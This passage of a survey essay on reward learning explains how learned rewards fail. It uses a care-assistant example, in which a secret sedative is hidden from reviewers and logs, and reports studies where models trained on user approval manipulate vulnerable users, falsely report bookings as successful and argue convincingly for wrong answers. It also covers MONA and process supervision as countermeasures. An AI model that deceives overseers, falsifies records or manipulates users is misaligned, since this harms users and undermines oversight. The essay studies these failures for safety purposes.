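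A restricted reward class can be one such assumption. Suppose the designer of the heroin AI removes the conditional rewards and also specifies that forced heroin makes everyone seek more, regardless of their preferences. The craving is then not evidence of a preference. Only the mild avoidance counts, so forcing heroin is worth −1 and leaving the person alone is worth 1. This seems the best case for a restricted class, but it works only because the designer also corrected the model of human choice.

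Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's reward when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour loses them a lot of that reward. They admit that their definition has no natural baseline, so failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their reward. The definition needs a default, as measures of counterfactual harm do.

Looking inside the person's decision process might help. In another of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have worked out that she probably has the better hand, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action through different calculations. To use that difference, a learner would have to know what the parts of the calculation represent.

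### How much can comparisons settle?

If the model of human choice is correct and the true reward is in the class, the prospects are much better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data:

| Data | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
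| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Bonuses that cancel out along each trajectory, apart from a constant, and rewards for steps that never occur |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

The uncertainty in the first two rows does no harm if the agent only needs an optimal policy in the same environment.

Noise helps here because it reveals how strong a preference is. A 60% preference implies a difference of 0.4 between totals, and a 90% preference implies a difference of 2.2. People who never made mistakes would choose the better option 100% of the time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only which option is better.

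These guarantees do not help with the 90% preference for talking, because no reward in that learner's class produced it.

A learned reward can also fail in a new environment. Suppose one candidate reward gives 0 for breaking bad news honestly, and another gives 10 if the patient then stays calm and −10 if she becomes upset. On a ward where half of all patients stay calm, both average 0, so they produce the same demonstrations. On a ward where 90% stay calm, the first still averages 0 but the second averages 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, rewards that fit the original data equally well can have any average value in the new environment. This ambiguity arises because the reward may depend on the next state. A narrower class, R(s, a), would remove it, but could not express an objection that depended on the next state.

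### A reviewer who never sees the drug

A learner with the right reward class can still miss a secret sedative if the people rating its behaviour never find out about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages from the user.

Suppose a reviewer sees how the patient is in the morning but not what happened overnight. A rested morning after talking is worth 10 points, a night lying awake 7, and a night with the secret sedative 6. Talking gets her to sleep 80% of the time, while the sedative always works. After talking succeeds, the assistant can also make the patient give the reviewer a long account of the night, which proves that no drug was used but lowers the value by 1 point.

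A trusting reviewer thinks that 10% of rested mornings without such an account involve a secret sedative, and rates each one 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A suspicious reviewer thinks that half of them do, and rates each one 8. The average ratings are:

| Policy | True value | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talk | 9.4 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Talk and give a long account | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
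| Secretly sedate | 6 | 9.6 | 8 |

An assistant trained on the trusting reviewer's ratings learns to drug the patient, although the reviewer objects to drugging. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant earns higher ratings than the best policy would and the reviewer overestimates its results more. An assistant trained on the suspicious reviewer's ratings learns to waste the patient's time with long accounts. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the reviewer underestimates the assistant less than the best policy, but the true value is lower.

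They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the highest-rated policy is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy is not the highest rated. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer and that the learner takes the ratings at face value.

A learner that knows what the reviewer believes can do better, but may still not have enough information. The trusting reviewer's rating of 9.6 fits values of 10 for talking and 6 for the sedative. It also fits 9 for talking and 15 for the sedative, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 15 = 9.6, and those values would make secret drugging the best policy. If the reviewer also gives a 6 to a night when she knows about the drug, the sedative's value must be 6 and the value of talking must be 10.

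*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a general condition for such ambiguity to disappear. It describes each trajectory by the features the evaluator cares about, such as honesty, and assumes that the trajectory's value is a weighted sum of them. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. This framework does not assume that a state-based reward produced the person's values, but that assumption can help reduce the ambiguity. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, requiring the return to be a sum of rewards for individual states leaves only one possibility (up to a constant), while a wider class would have admitted others.

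People can also misjudge what will happen later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that feedback causes similar problems whenever people are uncertain about what they have seen or what will follow.

### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Similarly, someone who prefers honest nights may value honesty itself or the better care it leads to.

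The usual formula assumes that people compare short clips only by the rewards within them. If they also consider what will follow, the learner may treat a useful step as a goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way and the comparisons are varied enough, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant.

Their simplest example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1 and a goal worth M. The agent can remain at the intermediate step or move on to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state. From there, each attempt to reach the intermediate step again succeeds with a small probability ε. Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the learner mistakenly gives the intermediate step a reward of 1:

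| Policy | True average per step | Average under the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep pursuing the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the intermediate step | −1 | 1 |

The agent stays at the intermediate step, which is the worst thing it can do. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients start by resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. If the AI treated each short success as a goal, it might repeat the easy exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

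A learner could misinterpret the patient's wish for disclosure in the same way. After a deception, people prefer a night that ends with a confession, partly because it begins to restore trust. A learner that gave every confession a positive reward could give the assistant a reason to deceive the patient and then confess. Widening the reward class would not correct this, because the error is in how the learner interprets people's choices.

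Choices also depend on what people think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed this in a study with human participants. A patient who thinks the assistant is bad at conversation may choose the sedative for that reason, and the learner may infer that the patient likes sedatives.

### When the assistant can choose what it learns

An assistant that keeps learning while it works can also influence the evidence it learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward by choosing whom to ask.

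Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change the reward it expects to learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point under either reward for asking its mother. It still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, rather than the 1 it would get after asking its father. It does this even though asking her is worse than asking its father under either reward alone. An assistant that learns the patient's wishes by asking her has a similar choice if it can ask before or after she takes a sedative.

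An agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent never asks, remains evenly split between the two rewards, and goes straight for the banker's money. It expects to score 4.9, but by the doctor reward it scores −0.1.

An agent can still manipulate the learning process even if it can't change the average reward function. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns 1 point if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that the point goes to a white win is still 50%, and the same is true for black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

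Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's observations reveal but the agent cannot change. For example, if the two parents always agree, asking either one only tells the child what both already think.

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the agent could maximise the reward that people would have written down if they had never turned it on. It can still pressure them into writing something else, but what they write under pressure is not evidence of what they would have written. As with natural shifts reward, the assistant would use the answer the patient would have given without the sedative.

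The drawback is that people must settle much more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the patient can change her instructions during her stay, an assistant that maximises whatever reward it ends up with may have a reason to influence those changes.

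## What do experiments with learned rewards show?

A wide class of reward functions is useful only if a learner can find the right one from the labels people have time to give. Experiments with simulated robots compare reward models with and without memory. Experiments with language models are more informative about manipulation, because their reward models usually already take the whole conversation as input and still go wrong.

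### Reward models with memory

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces five tasks in which the reward depends on the past. In one, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only after collecting a key in another zone. The state records only the agent's position, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key. A treatment that is acceptable only after consent has the same structure.

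Early and colleagues gave models whole trajectories, each labelled with its total reward, and the models had to work out the reward for every step. A baseline model scored each step separately, as a state-based reward does. The other models used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a summary of earlier inputs forward. On the key task, the baseline's mean squared error in predicting the totals was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the LSTM model that did best across all the tasks. In noise tests, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before that LSTM model did as badly as the baseline did with perfect labels, on all but one measure.

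The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave each agent the LSTM's summary as part of its state. With the best model, these agents performed almost as well as agents that had the true reward and the hidden information, and on two tasks they did better. Agents with the true reward but no hidden information did poorly. As with reward machines, the policy needs the memory as well as the reward.

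However, a program supplied every label, using rewards that Early and colleagues had written to depend on the past. They also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to summarise the relevant history, and sized the learner's memory to match. The experiment shows that a learner can recover a history-based preference if there is one, but it provides no evidence about how often people have such preferences.

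Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons by people, although the people were the researchers themselves. They made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset. Their model scores a clip of H steps as

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H·r_H

where each reward r can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, and each weight w can depend on the whole clip. A robot's fall can therefore count for more than an ordinary step. They trained agents on this reward, on two other learned rewards and on the benchmark's own reward. Each figure below is an average over four datasets. In the first two columns, 100 is roughly an expert's score, and the last column is a success rate in percent.

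| Reward | Four-legged robot in a maze | Hopping and walking robots | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, state-based | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Learned, LSTM | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| Learned, Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |
| Benchmark's own | 59 | 84 | 79 |

Memory probably explains only part of the improvement. The LSTM also had memory, but it improved results only slightly in the maze and made them worse with the robot arm. The Preference Transformer did well even when a program generated the comparisons from a state-based reward, which made the past irrelevant. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of history produced a reward that was easier to learn from. The agents in these tests also chose their actions from the current state alone, so they could not have followed a rule about past events that the state did not record.

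Their clearest case for memory is a one-legged robot that learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward has to keep track of how many times the robot has turned, and an agent with a state-based reward failed to learn the trick. This human preference depends on history, but it isn't an objection to being wronged.

People may also compare clips differently from how the learner assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change how people compare clips instead of changing the model. In one experiment, participants learned to judge clips from a delivery game by a particular statistic, such as regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available decisions. They practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs. When participants were trained on regret and the learner assumed they judged by it, their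 answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those of a control group.

This is a sensible way to teach a robot a task whose goal is already settled, but it would be a poor way to find out what a patient objects to. If she learned to compare two nights by adding up a fixed score for each state, her answers would no longer reflect her objection to the secret sedative whenever the state omitted it. The learner would predict her answers better because they no longer included the objection it couldn't represent.

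### Learning from an automaton, or repairing a reward

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, avoid human labels altogether. They write a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task, as a reward machine does, but they use it only to rank trajectories. In the basic version, a trajectory's score is

w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

with w_s much larger than w_d. A learner then finds a reward that reproduces the rankings. The designer has to say which trajectory is better, but does not have to decide how much each event is worth.

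Their six tasks include collecting a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon, and scanning stock in a warehouse before delivering it. They compared their method with a handwritten reward, a reward machine and a method based on temporal logic, among others. One version of their method learns the reward once, and another keeps updating it as the agent improves. The updating version had the highest reward per step of training in two of the four grid tasks, and both versions were competitive in the other two. Both beat all the baselines in the warehouse task and in one on mountainous terrain.

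These comparisons depend partly on the numbers that Alinejad and colleagues chose for the rival rewards. They also built in the preferences and gave the learned reward the automaton's memory state as an input, so the learner never had to discover which past events mattered. A hospital that could write an automaton for undisclosed deception would already know which past events mattered, but it would still need a way to detect the deception.

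Some bad rewards need no memory to fix. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a designer's flawed reward and learn a correction g from comparisons of whole trajectories:

R(s, a, s′) = R_flawed(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The method mostly compares an agent's behaviour under the current reward with that of a reference policy. When a comparison contradicts the flawed reward, the method favours lowering the reward for the rejected trajectory over raising it for the preferred one, because designers tend to be too optimistic about what their rewards will encourage. For example, rewarding average traffic speed can lead cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. On a set of benchmarks for such failures, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

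This method could recover a penalty for dosing the tea if the designer had rewarded sleep and forgotten about drugging. But it cannot recover a penalty for the later lie if the state omits the dose, because g has the same inputs as the flawed reward. The benchmarks could not reveal this limitation because their true rewards were also state-based.

### Reward models that read the whole conversation

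A reward model for a language model usually scores a prompt and a response together. In the popular design that Dong and colleagues describe, a pretrained language model turns the pair into a list of features, and a small final layer turns them into one number. In a chat, the prompt normally includes the earlier messages. If the assistant promises to wake the patient at six and later denies having promised, the input includes both messages.

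The transcript therefore serves as the state, so the theorem about promises missing from the state does not apply. Depending on its training data, such a model could learn to reward disclosure only after a deception, or to penalise an answer because of something the assistant wrote an hour earlier.

However, more memory would not solve several problems with transcripts. A transcript, like any other record, can omit the sedative in the tea, and it cannot show what the patient would have said if the assistant had asked her. A language model working as an agent also sends commands to other programs, which the person rating its work may never see. Even a complete record is of little use to a rater who lacks the time or skill to check it.

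### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from the people they talked to. The users were simulated by other language models, and the main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and a training method called KTO made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. There were 128,000 possible opening situations of four types:

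- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking program failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and the model learned to play down the risks.
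- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, notably the advice conversations, where users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Because not every user would reward harmful replies, they reduced the share of users who did in the therapy conversations. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and to encourage only them.

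To illustrate the incentive, suppose 80% of users give an honest reply a thumbs-up. An encouraging reply gets one from every user in the vulnerable 2%, but from only 10% of the others.

| Policy | Share of thumbs-up |
| --- | --- |
| Honest with everyone | 80% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 11.8% |
| Encouraging only with the vulnerable 2% | 80.4% |

Targeting vulnerable users gives the highest score, but the gain is so small that it would be hard to detect from the average. Testing the trained models was not much more effective. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training.

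A richer reward class would not have prevented these failures. KTO trains directly on the ratings without a separate reward model, so a narrow reward model could not have caused them. In the therapy conversations, the users saw everything and approved of it. A narrower reward would have done better in this example, because a reward that could not depend on who the user was would favour honesty, 80% to 11.8%. However, it would also rule out useful personalisation, and it would not protect users if most of them were vulnerable.

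The booking lie has a different cause. The system's records contained the failed command, and a user who had seen it could have rated the reply lower. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem of hidden evidence in theory, and the remedy is to give the rater more information.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies without changing the users' ratings. The first mixed in standard safety data, which did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It also improved scores on the standard tests, making the harmful models look safer. The second used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings. But the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder for a judge to recognise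 as manipulation.

These results come from simulated users, but a similar problem has occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed by weakening the signal that had limited flattery.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

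Companies more often train on ratings from paid workers than on ratings from users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two models to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for their answers, and a third to write programs. They trained the first with a reward specialised for the task, the second with a general reward learned from the public's choices between chatbots, and the third with a reward for code that passed the two simplest tests.

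Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the arguments could consult the passage but had three minutes, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten. The accuracy of the models barely improved, but people approved of their answers more often:

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
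| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. The wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often. That comparison suggests that the original rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

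A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more basic fault. Neither question-answering reward model received the passage. Each scored a question, two possible answers and an argument, so its score could reflect how plausible the argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model that wrote the arguments received only a short piece of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Training under these conditions could teach that model little beyond how to sound right.

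They repeated the training for the general reward with the full passage, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to little better than chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference.

Chandna and colleagues go further and attribute the original model's exploitation of its reward entirely to the missing text, but their own test does not support this. With the newer model, the learned reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy even when the passages were cut, so the model or the written reasoning must also have mattered. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but that is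 now weak evidence that ordinary training on raters' judgements has the same effect. In the programming task, the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun it with the full descriptions.

Wen and colleagues defend the design as a realistic model of judges who cannot read a long source for every answer. If it is realistic, it also shows the harm of relying on such judges. Of the failures here, only the one in question answering would probably have been reduced by a reward with richer inputs, and that reward lacked the text under discussion, not a memory of earlier events. Complete inputs would not have been enough for the programs, because two easy tests cannot distinguish a correct program from one that fails on harder cases.

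### Rewarding each step

Developers can also reward how a model works instead of only its final answer. Under process supervision, people or a trained model grade each step of a solution. This protects against right answers reached by bad reasoning, which a reward for the answer alone would encourage.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared grading only final answers with grading each reasoning step on school mathematics problems. Grading only final answers produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but grading steps gave better reasoning. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models to choose among many attempts at harder problems. A reward model trained on graded steps picked a correct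 solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers.

Grading individual steps required more labelling but did not lower measured accuracy. OpenAI's dataset contained about 800,000 step-level grades, whereas a computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem automatically. Mathematics is also a favourable case for grading steps because a competent grader can usually tell whether a written step is valid.

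A grader who scored each of the care assistant's actions and saw it dose the tea would penalise that action, even if the patient woke rested. Grading the assistant's written reasoning is less reliable. Williams and colleagues asked their manipulative models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. There, the models nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A grader who checked only whether each step sounded caring might approve the whole argument.

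### Approval before the results are in

An agent can also do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise only two things for each action, the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer may consider the action's long-term effects, but the agent gets no credit for its later results.

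Take again the assistant that can leave a sedative out of its own log, so that a reviewer rates the night 10 instead of 6 the next morning. An overseer who sees the assistant's choice in the evening gives 1 point for an accurate entry and 0 for an omission. With γ = 0.9, the evening's choice is worth:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records the sedative | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 1 |
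| Leaves it out | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |

Unlike the MONA agent, the ordinary agent falsifies the log. The overseer only needed to prefer an accurate entry, not to foresee how the omission would raise the next day's rating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In another, a model summarized a loan application for a later decision and could covertly include information it was not supposed to use. In the third, an agent in a grid could block a camera so that it could push more boxes into a hole than its designers wanted. MONA prevented these strategies without the researchers having to detect them. Agents trained with MONA earned less of the flawed reward than ordinarily trained agents, but did the intended tasks better. MONA is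 likely to give up more reward where the best plan looks bad or pointless to the overseer, because the agent then has no reason to discover it.

Like the myopic reward discussed earlier, MONA does not protect against manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Each of Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations had one reply and one rating, so there was no later reward to remove. An overseer can also approve the wrong action if misled in the way Wen and colleagues' raters were. If the overseer waits to see how the night turned out before giving approval, the assistant again has a reason to make the night look good.
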